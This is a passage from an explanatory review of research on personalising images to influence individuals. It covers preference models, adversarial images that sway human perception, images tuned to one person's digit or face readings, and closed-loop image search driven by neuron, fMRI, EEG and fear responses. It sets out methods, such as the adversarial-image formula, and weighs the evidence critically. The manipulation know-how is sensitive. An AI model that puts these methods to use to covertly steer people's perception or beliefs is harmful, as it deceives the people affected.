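where G describes the preferences of users in general and b_u is what sets this user apart. The fitting procedure penalises large values of b_u, so a user with little data stays close to G and moves away from it only as the evidence grows.

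For users with 31 to 60 past choices, this method predicted 77.1 per cent of their other choices. The improvement on shared weights was large enough to show that a few dozen choices carry useful information about a person. Removing G lowered the score only slightly, to 76.4 per cent, perhaps because the 50 dimensions already contain most of what the system learned from other people. Even for invented users whose tastes depended on just five measures and who never made an inconsistent choice, the method used 100 choices to predict only about 90 per cent of the rest.

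Maerten and colleagues' model uses a small set of a newcomer's ratings to find known users who liked similar pictures, then represents the newcomer as a weighted blend of those users. *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Model* (2025) is also based on the idea that users often share patterns of preference, and *PreferThinker* (2025) uses common visual elements to connect users whose tastes differ.

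This kind of pooling moves a system from individual tuning back towards targeting. The groups may be small, overlapping and unnamed, but the newcomer still sees what worked on similar people. This is efficient when the newcomer is similar in the ways that matter, but it fails for reactions that come from one person's history. If Ana, the non-swimmer in the earlier example, nearly drowned as a child, an advert that opens on deep water may put her off even if other beginners enjoy it. The system could learn this only from her own reactions, and one early swipe would count for little against thousands of other people's clicks.

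### A moving target

The calculations so far treat a person as fixed, and repeated showings as separate measurements of the same thing. But people don't react to the 8,000th showing of an advert as they did to the first, since boredom can lower the response and familiarity can raise it. *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022) describes the "mere exposure" effect, in which people come to prefer things they have seen more often. A system that shows an advert again therefore measures the advert and the effect of repetition together. Showing a new variant avoids repetition, but the system is then no longer measuring quite the same thing.

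Repeating an image may have little effect on a person's reactions in a short session. Bignardi and colleagues found that repetition explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in ratings. But their participants were rating pictures in a study, which is very different from seeing the same advert every evening for a month.

People also change over longer periods. Even when Hönekopp's participants rated the same faces just a week apart, their two sets of ratings correlated at only about 0.73. Some of the mismatch is carelessness and some may be a real change of mind, but two sessions aren't enough to tell them apart. A system can allow for such drift by giving old reactions less weight, but it then has less data to learn from. Suppose someone sees ten adverts a day, and the system halves the weight of a reaction every 30 days. Its record of that person will never hold more information than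 about 870 equally weighted reactions would, so it could never complete the test that needed 16,300.

### When the objective is only a stand-in

A system can measure viewing time or clicks after every item, but it can rarely measure belief or lasting behaviour. If its objective, such as viewing time, is only loosely related to persuasion, much of the search is wasted. Let r be the correlation between the surrogate model's predictions and the objective, and s the correlation between the objective and persuasion. If the predictions are related to persuasion only through the objective, the expected gain in persuasion is about r × s × E[largest of N standard normal draws]. With r at 0.25 and s at an invented 0.2, choosing the best of 100 candidates gains 0.13 standard deviations of persuasion, compared with 0.63 if the objective were persuasion itself. Scoring 10,000 candidates raises the gain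 only to 0.19.

Measuring the real outcome would solve that problem but make the noise much worse. Suppose 0.1 per cent of showings lead to a purchase, and a better advert would raise this to 0.12 per cent. That is the same relative improvement as raising the click rate from 5 to 6 per cent, but detecting it takes about 430,000 showings of each version instead of 8,150. Votes are even harder to learn from, since each person casts one only every few years. A company can collect enough purchases by combining many customers, and can learn from them which clicks tend to lead to sales. But this again relies on pooled data, and the link between clicking and buying may be different for any one customer.

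A long search can also weaken the link it relies on between the measured reaction and persuasion. Among ordinary clips, people may watch longer when they find the argument interesting, so viewing time and persuasion rise together. A search for extreme viewing times may end up with clips of car crashes, which hold attention without making any argument. The oversaturated pictures in Maerten and colleagues' tests are a milder case of the same failure.

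### Is persuasion a hard computation?

Noise and drift would not matter to a persuader who already knew exactly how someone would respond. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, argues that persuasion can be difficult even then. In this model, a sender has a set of facts and chooses which to report. The receiver's beliefs are a probability distribution π over possible states of the world, and each fact rules out some of those states. Given a claim E and a threshold p, the question is whether some selection R of the facts makes

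π(E | R) ≥ p,

so that the receiver's belief in the claim, after hearing those facts, reaches the threshold. A lawyer faces this question when deciding which evidence would make a jury at least 90 per cent sure.

Wojtowicz proved that this problem, called informational persuasion, is NP-complete. A proposed selection of facts is quick to check, but finding one is at least as hard as solving any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Unless P = NP, which is an open question, no method can solve every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of facts. The problem is hard because each fact can change the significance of the others. Wojtowicz suggests that this helps explain why people accept other people's arguments even when all the information is public, since following an argument is easier than finding it.

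To prove that persuasion is computationally hard, Wojtowicz translates exact cover into a persuasion problem. Exact cover is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of a set's given subsets together contain every element exactly once. The translation has a gap, because it treats subsets as non-overlapping whenever no element belongs to all of them. For example, no element belongs to all three of the subsets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, but each pair overlaps. In the resulting persuasion problem, reporting all three corresponding facts convinces the receiver completely, although no exact cover exists.

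The theorem still holds, because another NP-complete puzzle, set cover, can replace exact cover. It asks whether K or fewer of n subsets can together contain every element, where K is less than n. The persuasion problem has these parts:

- One state for each element counts against the claim and has weight n.
- One state for each subset supports the claim and has weight 1.
- One further state counts against the claim and has weight n − K. No fact rules it out.
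- One fact for each subset rules out the elements in that subset, along with that subset's supporting state.

Dividing the weights by their total gives the probabilities. Every fact now both helps and harms the sender's case. The receiver's belief in the claim can reach one half only if the sender rules out every element with at most K facts, and finding those facts is the same as solving set cover.

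This is a worst-case result, and many cases are easy. In Wojtowicz's example, each fact is a random measurement and the claim is that the true average is high, so the sender just reports the highest measurements. NP-completeness also applies to the problem of finding a selection that reaches the threshold whenever one exists. A persuader can do well without being guaranteed to find one, just as choosing the best of 100 pictures helps even if a better picture is possible.

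Images differ from the facts in Wojtowicz's model in other ways. A picture can move someone without giving them any information, and the model covers only belief changes that follow from information. Similar pictures tend to get similar reactions, so a search can improve a picture in small steps. This is harder with facts, because adding one can reverse the meaning of the rest.

A planned series of adverts is closer to Wojtowicz's problem, because each advert can change how the viewer reacts to the next. With 20 clips, there are about 1.9 million possible series of five different clips, and one viewer could watch very few of them.

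## Can an altered image change what a particular person sees?

Naming what is in a picture is one of the easiest responses to measure, and image-recognition programs already do it. Such a program can therefore stand in for a viewer, as a surrogate model, before anyone has collected that viewer's reactions. Several research groups have used these programs to alter photographs and then checked whether people's answers changed too. In most of the experiments, everyone saw images made with the same models. Two studies from 2025 fitted models to individuals, and one of them used these models to steer what each person reported.

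### Making an adversarial image

An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered slightly so that a machine vision system misclassifies it. Suppose a photograph shows a vase, and an attacker wants a neural network (here, a program that has learned to recognise objects from labelled examples) to classify it as a cat. For any image X, the network gives a probability P(cat | X). A digital colour image is a list of numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel, and software can calculate whether raising or lowering each number would make "cat" more likely. It moves every number a little in the helpful direction, then repeats the calculation on the result:

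X_new = clip(X_old + α × sign(∇ log P(cat | X_old))).

The gradient, ∇ log P, gives the direction and strength of each number's effect. The sign function keeps only the direction, and α sets the size of the step. "Clip" keeps each number within a fixed distance ε of its original value, so with ε at 2, a value of 120 must stay between 118 and 122. Each change has little effect by itself, but an image 256 pixels square contains nearly 200,000 numbers, and the changes all push the network's output in the same direction.

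Nobody can calculate this gradient for a human brain. Researchers work around this because adversarial images often transfer, meaning an image made to fool one network also fools others. An image that fools several networks is more likely to fool a new one. If human vision relies on some of the same features, the image might affect people as well.

### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues made images to fool ten networks at once. They gave each network an extra stage that blurred the image away from its centre, as the eye does. Then 38 people sorted photographs into two categories, such as cat or dog, or spider or snake. Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that interrupted further visual processing. People make mistakes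 at this speed even with ordinary photographs, so a weak influence may show in their answers.

The alterations had an ε of 32, large enough for people to notice. Any visible speckling might make a dog harder to recognise, so the researchers also showed photographs with the same alteration flipped upside down. The flipped pattern is just as strong but no longer lines up with the picture, and it hardly affected the networks. People made more mistakes with the original alteration than with the flipped one. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report the same experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and put the difference at between 4 and 9 percentage points.

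Extra mistakes do not prove that the dogs looked like cats. In another condition, neither available answer was right. For example, people saw a picture of an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog", and had to call it a cat or a dog. More than half the time, they chose the category that the alteration favoured, and this held for every pair of categories tested. The effect was clear when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

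With unlimited time, people generally recognised the original object. In a later, untimed version of the cat and dog test, 50 people misclassified 13.5 per cent of the altered images and 8.9 per cent of the flipped controls. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may be partly due to the alteration covering up useful details.

### Two near-identical pictures and no time limit

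Veerabadran and colleagues then ran three experiments with small alterations and no time limit. People saw two versions of one photograph side by side and chose which looked more like, for example, a cat. Both versions showed the same object, so recognising it did not help them choose. The researchers set ε at 2, 4, 8 or 16. Nearly 400 people took part in each experiment, and each made 96 choices, plus eight with obvious answers to check that they were paying attention.

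| Photograph | The two versions | How often people chose the version the networks favoured |
|---|---|---|
| A cat | One altered to be more cat-like to the networks, one to be less so | 53 to 55 per cent |
| Another object, such as an omelette | One altered towards "cat", one with the same alteration mirrored left to right | 55 to 57 per cent |
| Another object | One altered towards "cat", one towards "truck" | 55 to 57 per cent |

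Cats and trucks were only two of the categories. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals for the average over all four values of ε. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The bias grew with ε but was already reliable in every experiment when ε was 2. At that size, people in the cat-or-truck experiment chose the favoured version 52 per cent of the time, while a neural network that had played no part in making the images chose it 85.3 per cent of the time.

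The experiments make up for one another's weaknesses. When both versions came from a photograph of a cat, the "more cat-like" one might just have been sharper. Mirroring the alteration keeps its strength the same, but people found the unmirrored version more distorted and could have chosen it for that reason, though a follow-up found that they had not. The cat-or-truck experiment is the most convincing because people picked the more cat-like version of a pair in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like version of the same pair in others. Someone who always chose the sharper or more distorted picture would give the same answer to both questions and be right half the time.

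Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, a plain-language account for Google DeepMind, that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. They could still see clearly what the original object was. The alterations influenced a comparison that people had almost no other basis for making, but didn't change what they would have called the object.

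An effect this small would be very hard to detect in one person's answers. Telling a true rate of 52 per cent from 50 per cent would take about 4,900 choices from that person, and telling 56 per cent from 50 would take about 540, by the same kind of calculation as for the click rates above. Veerabadran and colleagues could detect the bias because they pooled hundreds of people. The networks were also poor at predicting which images would bias people most. Across images, the correlation between the bias in people and the bias in a network that had not been used to make the images was between 0.13 and 0.29, depending on the experiment. This limits how well a search could pick out the most effective alterations.

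### Do people and machines really agree?

Before these experiments, psychologists disagreed about how far people and networks respond to the same things. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people several kinds of adversarial image, including abstract patterns that a network confidently classified as a bagel or a pinwheel, and asked them to guess the network's label. With two labels to choose from, participants were right 74 per cent of the time. With 48 labels, 88 per cent of participants did better than chance.

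Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. Choosing from 48 labels, the average participant matched the network on only about 10 per cent of images, compared with 2 per cent expected from guessing. The 88 per cent figure was so high because it counted everyone who had matched the network on at least two of the 48 images, and half of those who had matched it on one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that the same method would count about 45 per cent of blindfolded participants as agreeing with the network.

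They also ran new experiments in which the wrong labels were harder to rule out. The network had classified one pattern, a bright orange curve, as a volcano. Instead of random alternatives, participants now chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which might include an orange curve. Agreement with the network across ten such images was 28.5 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, compared with 49.8 per cent in another group who saw random alternatives. Agreement was no better than chance for patterns the researchers generated themselves, which resembled television static. They concluded that people had been making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

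The 2023 experiments answer part of this objection. Veerabadran and colleagues report how often people chose each version, so readers can see when an effect is weak. They found no sign that a few unusual images had produced the result in the cat-or-truck experiment. They also asked two questions about the same pair, which rules out a general preference for one picture as the explanation.

But every pairing in that experiment set an animal against an object: sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, elephant and clock. Dujmović and colleagues had found that agreement between people and networks nearly vanished when the alternatives resembled each other. A faint rounded texture might make an omelette seem more like a cat than a truck without making it seem more like a cat than a dog. The experiments therefore show that the alterations carry some information that people can use, but not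 that people and networks recognise a cat in the same way. The two research groups also don't disagree much about the size of the effect, since a bias of 2 points in people, against 35 in a network, is weak agreement.

The choice of network also matters. Veerabadran and colleagues had people compare alterations made with two types of network, and people favoured those from the type that relied more on shape and less on texture. Alterations made with a better surrogate model might therefore have a larger effect.

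### Stronger effects from robust networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects by using networks that are harder to fool. These networks are trained on adversarial images with their correct labels, so they learn to ignore the alterations. An attacker can still fool them, but only with larger changes, which tend to look more meaningful to people.

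The researchers limited the total change to an image, not the largest change to any one number:

√(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_D²) ≤ 30.

Each δ is the change to one of the D = 150,528 numbers that make up the image, each between 0 and 1. By this measure, two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130, and people can usually still recognise an object after random changes of up to 30. The 119 participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and then chose one of nine animal categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

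With a total change of 30, alterations designed only to hide the original animal succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. Alterations aimed at a particular other animal led people to report that animal 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 11 per cent. On ordinary photographs from the internet and social media, the figure was 55 per cent. Blending in part of a real picture of the other animal, up to the same limit, did not have this effect. The alterations that hid the original animal worked about equally well at any viewing time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds.

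Standard networks produced no targeted effect in this test, although Veerabadran and colleagues had found a small one. The difference is probably due to the tasks. Comparing two nearly identical pictures can reveal an influence far too weak to change the name someone gives to an animal.

Gaziv and colleagues' alterations were small compared with the differences between photographs, but not tiny. Spread evenly, a total change of 30 would move every pixel value by about 20 on the scale from 0 to 255, which is more than the largest limit in the side-by-side experiments. At that strength, a network can add recognisable parts of a bird to a picture of a dog, so someone who reports a bird may be describing the picture reasonably. A persuader who wants people to see a bird could simply show them a picture of one, but it is still surprising how little of the original photograph has to change.

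The alterations were the same for every viewer. Gaziv and colleagues leave open which alterations would work on everyone and which would work only on some people.

### Making two people disagree

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested individual differences directly in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, with a method they call BAM (Boundary Alignment Manipulation). They used handwritten digits because one person may read an untidy digit as a 3 and another as a 5.

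They first needed many such figures. A diffusion model drew digits close to the boundary at which a network's answer changes from one digit to another. One way to find these is to look for an image that two networks classify differently, by minimising

L = H(p₁, q₁) + H(p₂, q₂).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign to each digit. The targets q₁ and q₂ might be "3" for the first network and "7" for the second. The cross-entropy H is small when a network's output matches its target. The diffusion model keeps the result looking like handwriting instead of noise.

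Wei and colleagues recruited 400 people to identify the digits and excluded those who did badly on ordinary handwritten ones. The remaining 246 gave 116,715 answers about 19,943 images, or roughly six per image. This collection is called variMNIST, after MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

The researchers then trained networks to predict the answers. A network trained on the whole group's answers was about 20 percentage points more accurate than one that had learned only to recognise digits. Further training on one person's answers made predictions for that person about 5 points more accurate than the group network's, and it helped for 241 of the 246 participants. The participants fell into eight clusters, and a network tuned to one person predicted others in the same cluster better than people outside it. Targeting a cluster might therefore achieve part of what individual tuning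 does.

For the steering experiment, 18 people came to the laboratory in groups of three. Each person was paired with both others in the group, making 18 pairs in all. Everyone first identified about 500 digits from variMNIST, and the researchers fitted a network to each person's answers. For each pair, they then put the two people's networks into the formula above and generated about 180 new images that the two should read differently.

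Suppose an image is meant to look like a 3 to Ana and a 7 to Ben. Wei and colleagues count it as a success if one person answers 3 and the other answers 7, whichever way round. If both answer 3 or both answer 7, the result is a "bias", and if either gives any other digit, it is a failure. A second measure, the targeted ratio, is the share of successes in which Ana answers 3 and Ben answers 7, as intended. If the images contained no information about which person would give which answer, this ratio should be about 50 per cent.

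The personalised images raised the success rate by about 3 percentage points and the targeted ratio by about 12, compared with the variMNIST images from the first round. The researchers had made those earlier images without fitting a network to anyone.

The 12 points apply only to the successes, so the effect on all the images is smaller. As a made-up starting point, suppose that 20 in 100 of the original images had made the two people in a pair disagree, and that half of those, or 10 in 100, had done so in the intended direction. With a success rate of 23 per cent and a targeted ratio of 62 per cent, the system would have produced the intended disagreement with about 14 images in 100, four more than the originals.

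The higher success rate may not come from personal fit. The new networks had learned from the whole group's answers as well as the individual's, while the networks behind the original images had not learned from anyone's. Better knowledge of people in general could have produced images that divide people more often. Images made for a different pair would have been a fairer comparison, as in Maerten and colleagues' test of personalised pictures.

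The improvement in direction is harder to explain this way, because a model of people in general can't predict whether Ana or Ben is more likely to answer 3. The improvement is therefore the best evidence in these studies that a system can tune an image to an individual. It could still reflect how the two people tend to answer rather than what they see. If Ben tends to choose 7 when unsure, a network fitted to Ben's answers will learn that habit, and the new images will be based partly on it.

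The conditions were also favourable, because participants answered every question and each answer was one of ten digits, which is more informative than a swipe or a click. Even so, the system needed about 500 answers from each person. It updated its models only once, between the two rounds, so this was not yet a closed loop. Wei and colleagues suggest choosing the most informative images for each person and feeding the answers back into the model, which should reduce the number of answers needed.

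The researchers also repeated the prediction stage with pictures of animals, and personal data improved accuracy by about 2 points over the group model. They did not try to steer anyone's answers with these pictures.

### Ambiguous faces

The same laboratory applied the method to facial expressions. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated faces that a neural network could not clearly assign to one of two emotions, such as anger and fear. Participants saw each face for a fifth of a second and chose one of six emotions. After attention checks, 66 of the 100 participants remained, and they gave 22,450 answers about 1,678 faces. For nearly 80 per cent of the faces, roughly 60 per cent or more of the answers were one of the two intended emotions.

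Networks fitted to individuals predicted each person's answers 1 to 3.5 percentage points better than networks fitted to the group, depending on the type of network, compared with 5 points better for digits. People may differ less in how they read faces than in how they read digits, or their answers about faces may be less consistent. With only a few hundred answers from each person, it is hard to tell which. Deng and colleagues did not try to make anyone see a particular emotion.

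Faces are more relevant to persuasion than digits, because a voter who thinks a candidate looks angry may judge the candidate differently from one who thinks the candidate looks afraid. But a person can recognise fear in a face without feeling it, and the participants gave no opinion of the people they saw.

### From a forced choice to persuasion

A forced choice rules out the answers people would be most likely to give outside a laboratory, such as "neither" or "I can't tell". Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. Similarly, someone who picks the more cat-like of two omelettes still believes that both are omelettes. The alteration had some influence on the choice but did not give the person a false belief.

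An ambiguous digit is different, because the viewer may sincerely believe it is a 3. The belief is trivial, and nothing in the experiment contradicts it. On a restaurant bill, the other prices and the total would help show whether the digit was a 3 or a 7, and the viewer could also look again or ask.

Steering perception could matter more when an unclear picture is the main evidence. For example, if a blurred photograph shows a man holding what could be a phone or a gun, a system that made a viewer see a gun might well change what that viewer believes about the man. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that perception can be steered this way for some images, but their system needed hundreds of the viewer's answers about similar pictures and still had only a modest effect. It would be easier to deceive the viewer by generating a clear picture of a gun.

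Altered images might also change people's impressions without changing what they recognise. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues speculated that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the politician seem more or less trustworthy. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues still described this as an open question. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote both papers, has since warned more broadly about manipulation, based on such results. Researchers could test the idea directly by showing people two versions of a portrait and asking in which one the person looks more trustworthy.

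Even if 52 per cent of answers favoured the altered portrait, that would not mean 2 per cent of voters would change their vote. A very weak influence can decide a side-by-side test, but in an election voters would also weigh the candidates' parties, policies and everything else they know about them.

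## Can images be tuned to one person's brain responses or feelings?

Researchers tuned the personalised digits to people's answers. Others have searched for images that produce a chosen brain response or feeling. The strongest results come from monkeys, because researchers can put electrodes inside their brains and record individual neurons.

### Images that drive single neurons

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019), monkeys kept their eyes on a fixed point while pictures appeared for a tenth of a second each. Electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex, a part of the brain that responds to complex shapes, recorded how often a neuron or a small cluster of neurons fired.

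An image generator turned lists of 4,096 numbers into pictures, and a closed-loop evolutionary search scored each picture by how much it made a real neuron fire. The search started with 40 random grey textures. After each round, a program kept the ten pictures that had made the neuron fire most and made 30 new ones by mixing and randomly changing the lists behind the more successful pictures. This continued for up to 250 rounds, over one to three hours.

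The neurons' firing in response to the generated pictures changed reliably in 45 of 46 experiments, and nearly always increased. Ponce and colleagues also kept showing a fixed set of ordinary reference pictures. Responses to these stayed about the same or fell slightly, so the neurons had not simply become more active. The strongest response to a generated picture differed reliably from the strongest response to a reference picture in 25 experiments, and was stronger in 24 of them.

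In a later comparison with 2,550 natural images, one recording site responded slightly more to photographs of a person who visited the monkeys every day, wearing a protective mask and gown, than to any image from the search. The images the search evolved for this site looked a little like that person. This is only one site in one monkey, but it suggests that such a search can produce images that partly reflect an individual's experience.

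Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a different method. They recorded how neurons in monkeys' V4, an earlier visual area, responded to a set of pictures. They then built a model to predict the firing at each recording site and used it to design new images. When the monkeys saw these images, the targeted sites fired more than they did for natural images. The researchers could also control many sites partly independently of one another, though they call the method "not yet perfect".

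Ponce's search needed the neuron's response in every round, while Bashivan's needed recordings only at the start, to build the model, and at the end, to test the images. But according to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, which reuses the data, three monkeys saw each image 31 to 51 times, more often than most people would watch an advert, and the responses were averaged.

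Strong firing is also hard to interpret. According to *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, a single neuron might respond strongly to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge, so an image that makes it fire strongly may not mean anything in particular to the animal. Nobody tested whether the evolved images changed what the monkeys wanted or did.

### What fMRI and EEG measure

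Most research on people has to measure brain activity from outside the head, although doctors implant electrodes in the brains of some neurological patients. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of neurons by several seconds. It divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, typically about two millimetres across, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. fMRI is fairly good at showing where activity changed but poor at showing when, and the person has to lie still in a scanner.

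EEG samples the brain's electrical activity hundreds of times a second, so it can show how a response unfolds after a picture appears. But each electrode picks up a mixture of signals from many parts of the brain, along with interference from blinks and muscles.

An encoding model is a surrogate model that predicts brain activity from an image or video. To build one, researchers record a person's responses to many pictures and pass the same pictures through an image-recognition network. They then fit a formula that links the two, such as

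ŷ(I) = w · φ(I) + b.

Here φ(I) is the list of features that the network extracts from image I. The weights w measure how much each feature raises or lowers the response of a particular brain area, b is a constant, and ŷ(I) is the predicted response.

A search can use this formula to score any number of images without scanning anyone. But the search tends to pick images whose scores are too high, so someone still has to view those images while a scanner or an EEG cap records the response.

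### Images made for one person's face area

Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, tested images tuned to individual people's brain responses. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of fMRI recordings from eight people who each saw 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. They built an encoding model of each person's brain responses, then averaged the models' predictions to make a group model.

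Gu and colleagues used the group model to select photographs and generate pictures for three brain areas, including FFA1, part of the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces. Six new volunteers viewed 480 of these images in a scanner. In all three areas, images meant to produce a high response produced more activity than those meant to produce an average one. The generated pictures did no better than the best photographs in the face and body areas, and worse in an area that responds to words. The researchers suggest this was because the generator could not produce readable text.

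The responses to these 480 images then provided the data for a personal model of each volunteer. That is only about 2 per cent of the data behind each of the original eight models, so Gu and colleagues combined those models instead of starting afresh:

ŷ_new(I) = a₁ŷ₁(I) + a₂ŷ₂(I) + … + a₈ŷ₈(I) + b.

Only the eight weights and the constant b had to be fitted for each volunteer. This method also borrows from other people, and it will mostly miss anything that sets a newcomer apart from all eight of them.

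In a second session, the volunteers saw images meant to activate their own FFA1, images meant for other volunteers and images from the group model. The table shows how much more activity the images generated for each person produced in five face areas, listed from earlier to later in face processing.

| Face area | Own images compared with group images | Own images compared with other volunteers' images |
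|---|---|---|
| Occipital | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| FFA1 (the target) | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| FFA2 | 0.08 | 0.11* |
| Medial temporal | 0.21* | 0.18* |
| Anterior temporal | 0.12 | 0.13* |

The units are normalised brain activity, and an asterisk marks a difference that stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In FFA1, the only target, personal images did not reliably produce higher responses than either alternative. The higher responses to personalised images that the paper's abstract reports occurred only in later areas that the search did not target. For photographs, personal selection brought no reliable gain in any area, and in one area the group model's choices did better.

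The gains in the later areas may still be real. Gu and colleagues suggest that people's brains respond more similarly to the basic layout of a face than to higher-level features, such as those used to recognise someone. But the apparent increase from earlier to later areas was not statistically significant, and six people are too few to be sure either way.

Brain responses to images do seem to differ from person to person. When two volunteers saw the same images, their responses in a given brain area correlated at between 0 and 0.35, and in most cases a volunteer's own responses to repeated images were more consistent than that. The images worked best in people whose responses the model predicted most accurately, so more data from each person might help, but collecting it would take more hours in a scanner.

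### The amygdala

A persuader would probably care less about a face area than about the amygdala, a structure deep in each half of the brain that is involved in emotion and motivation. In *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, Jang and Kragel (2025) built encoding models of the amygdala from fMRI recordings of 20 people watching the film *500 Days of Summer*. They then used each person's model to generate images meant to activate the whole amygdala or one of four parts of it.

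Jang and Kragel tested these images on the encoding models rather than on people, so every response they report is a prediction. For three of the four parts, the models predicted a stronger response to images made for that part than to other images.

The models also predicted amygdala activity poorly. Their predictions correlated with the recorded activity at only about 0.046, compared with 0.217 in early visual areas. If the earlier formula for choosing among candidates applies, using such a model to pick the best of 100 images would raise the recorded response by about 0.12 standard deviations. The true effect on the amygdala could be larger, because noise in the recordings lowers the correlation.

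*NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) made personal images for the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset but tested them only on models. The images it showed to people were made with a group model. To make the personal images, the system started from the same 1,000 photographs for each person and each of six visual areas, and changed each photograph step by step to raise the predicted response. A second encoding model, which had not guided these changes, was then used to select the best 50 results.

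The separate judge makes it less likely that the search only exploited one model's errors. The results differed between people. For the face area, two participants' best images featured young children, while another's mostly showed groups of adults. People whose favourite photographs were alike, according to the second model, tended to get similar generated images. The correlation across pairs of people was 0.80 for the face area but weak for some other areas.

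But both models learned from the same person's recordings, so they could share mistakes. The eight people also never saw the images made for them, so we don't know whether those images would have activated their brains more than images made for somebody else.

For the amygdala, Chen and colleagues averaged all eight people's models. They took 65 photographs with a predicted response close to zero and generated two new versions of each, one to raise the response and one to lower it. The versions meant to raise it mostly showed faces with strong expressions, while those meant to lower it mostly showed buildings and vehicles. Six new volunteers viewed these images in a scanner, along with the original photographs and those with the highest and lowest predicted responses from a set of 72,000 photographs.

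The images designed to raise amygdala activity did so, compared with the original photographs. Those designed to lower it had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Neither kind did measurably better than the corresponding photographs chosen from a large library. Everyone saw the same images, so the experiment did not test whether images can be tuned to one person. It also measured only amygdala activity, not how the volunteers felt.

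### MindPilot step by step

Scanners are too slow and expensive for most closed loops. *MindPilot* uses EEG instead. It searches for the image

u* = arg max sim(f(g(u)), y_target).

In this formula, g(u) is the EEG response to image u, and f extracts the features of interest from it. The target y_target is a set of the same features from a response that the system wants to reproduce, and "sim" measures how closely the two match. The search runs as follows:

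1. The system shows some randomly chosen images and obtains an EEG response to each.
2. It compares each response with the target and raises the scores of the images that match best.
3. It also raises the scores of similar-looking images, because they are likely to produce similar responses.
4. It picks the next images at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked. It can also combine features of successful images and have a diffusion model draw new ones, guided by a surrogate model of the scores so far.
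5. It repeats the process with the new images.

The researchers first ran this search without any viewers. They built encoding models from the EEG recordings of ten people in a public dataset, who had each seen 16,540 pictures four times. The models' predictions correlated with the real recordings at about 0.33; noise in the recordings would have limited even a very good model to about 0.39. In one set of simulations, where 1 would be a perfect match, the average similarity to the target was 0.60 for random images, 0.74 after one step and 0.85 at the best step. All these responses were predicted, so the simulations show that the search can bring an encoding model's predictions closer to a target, but not that it can do the same with a real person's brain responses.

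The researchers then ran the live test described earlier, in which ten people compared a series of images with a target picture they had memorised. The system chose the images using only the EEG responses. The participants' similarity ratings, which served as a check, rose over the ten steps.

The researchers also report that the EEG-based scores agreed with the ratings. They excluded four of the ten participants from that analysis because of poor recordings, but give no numerical threshold for exclusion. The agreement among the remaining six may be better than a new user could expect, especially outside a laboratory.

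Even a perfect result on this task would mainly reflect visual similarity. Pictures that look alike tend to produce similar EEG responses, so a search for pictures that produce the target's response should find ones that look like the target.

The mood task targeted a feeling, using participants' own ratings instead of EEG. Participants saw each image for two seconds and rated how it made them feel, from 0 (sad or unpleasant) to 1 (happy or pleasant). The system used these ratings to choose or generate the next images. Over ten steps, the average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60.

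The paper's description of the task mentions no control sequence, such as a series of random images or one adapted to somebody else. That makes the rise hard to interpret, because the starting pool of 127 images included sad and unpleasant ones that most people would rate low. As an invented example, suppose people's ratings of the pool were spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.8, with an average of 0.45. Removing every image rated below 0.4 would raise the average to 0.60 for everybody, without any personalisation.

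### Fear ratings and sweating

Valevicius, Haddad and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2024), in *Evolving synthetic images for the control of affective experience*, showed 20 people AI-generated pictures of animals and asked how afraid each one made them feel, while a sensor measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. An evolutionary search produced ten generations of eight images under each of three conditions. The search used the fear ratings as its objective in one condition, skin conductance in another, and random numbers in the control.

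In the last three generations, the images evolved from fear ratings scored 1.67 points higher for fear on a ten-point scale than the control images. The control images came from the same generator and went through the same number of rounds, so the feedback caused the difference.

The images evolved from skin conductance scored 0.05 points lower than the controls, which is no real difference. Yet like the images evolved from fear ratings, they mostly showed insects or insect-like creatures, while the control images tended to show mammals. The search had apparently found the right kind of animal but not the details that make one frightening. Valevicius and colleagues used only ratings and skin conductance in this study, but they propose guiding the search with real-time fMRI measurements of brain activity next.

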